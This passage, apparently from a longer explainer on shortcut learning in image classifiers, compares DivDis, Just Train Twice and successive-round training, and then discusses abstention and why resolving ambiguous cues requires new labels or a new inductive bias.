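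With four labelled examples from the new conditions, DivDis outperformed last-layer retraining and ordinary training that each used 128.

DivDis doesn't always outperform other methods when the training set already contains some exceptions to the shortcut. On standard CelebA, its worst-group accuracy was 55.0%, compared with 81.1% for Just Train Twice. But the 81.1% result relied on group labels to choose the training settings. When researchers chose the settings by average accuracy instead, Just Train Twice fell to 40.6% and DivDis stayed at 55.0%.

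Lee and colleagues suggest that a person could sometimes choose a head without labelling any new pictures, by checking which part of a training picture each head uses. In their pictures combining a digit with a photograph, maps of influential pixels showed that one head used the digit and the other the photograph. This would be harder for swans, because their colour and shape occupy much of the same area.

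Yunis's successive training rounds don't need any pictures from the new conditions. After each round, his method takes the three strongest directions in each layer's weights and prevents the next round from using them. In the images that combined digits and photographs, replacing the photograph with one from the other class hardly changed the early networks' answers. In later rounds, the same replacement raised the error rate above 60%, so those networks relied on the photograph.

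This method did not carry over well to larger networks. Yunis trained groups of networks on small ImageNet pictures and tested how well a simple classifier could use their combined features on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred categories. His method reached 30.4% accuracy, hardly better than the 29.8% from networks that differed only in their random starts. Penalising similarity between the networks' representations raised accuracy to 35.7%, but he found no such benefit for language models.

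Even when the method works, someone still has to choose which network to use. If one round produced a colour classifier and a later round produced a shape classifier, both would label the original collection correctly.

### Declining to answer

A classifier can also decline to label a black swan and pass the image to a person, which is called abstention. Usually, the classifier answers only when its most likely label has a probability above a set threshold, such as 90%.

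This may not catch a black swan. The two-input classifier with a colour signal of 2 gave a black swan a 95% probability of being a dog, so it would still answer. If training continues until white swans have a score of 10, the probability of "dog" for a black swan rises to 99.8%. This probability measures how strongly the network's rule favours a label, and does not account for other rules that would fit the training pictures equally well.

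Low confidence can still identify some conflict images, especially if a network gives both cues similar weight. When the colour and shape signals are equal, the two-input classifier gives a black swan about 50% for each label. ResNet-50 assigned only 63.9% to its first choice for the cat with elephant skin, so a 90% threshold would have flagged that image.

Comparing several ordinary networks may not reveal that an image's cues conflict, since the networks can all rely on the same cue, as Scimeca's did. The heads of DivDis are more useful, because a colour head and a shape head agree on white swans and black dogs but disagree on black swans. The classifier could abstain whenever they disagree.

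How often the classifier abstains depends on which rules it considers. If it answered only when every possible rule that fits the training data agreed, it would abstain on every kind of picture without a training label, which for real photographs means almost everything it had not already seen. To be useful, it has to ignore most of the possible rules, and choosing which to ignore requires an inductive bias.

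### Can a remedy avoid both new evidence and a new bias?

A method that receives only the pictures and labels probably can't produce a classifier that labels black swans correctly for every team, at least if the classifier always has to answer. As with the renamed labels in the first section, the method can't systematically produce different classifiers for a team that wants to sort animals by kind and one that wants to sort them by colour. Whichever label it chooses for a black swan will be wrong for one of the teams.

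The method can give both teams the right answer only if it receives information that differs between them. A labelled black swan would be enough, as would an instruction to keep the label when the colour changes. A prompt asking what kind of animal is in the picture also supplies this information. Without such information, a different penalty or architecture can change the answer only by changing the inductive bias.

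Unlabelled black swans would be the same for both teams. They can help DivDis find a colour rule and a shape rule, but only labels that a person adds afterwards can show which rule a team wants.

Reweighting a collection that already contains exceptions is a less obvious case. The two teams would label those pictures differently, so the collection already contains the evidence, but a classifier trained in the ordinary way can memorise the exceptions and keep the colour rule for everything else. Just Train Twice adds no training labels, but changes the learner's bias so that the existing exceptions have more influence on the rule it learns.
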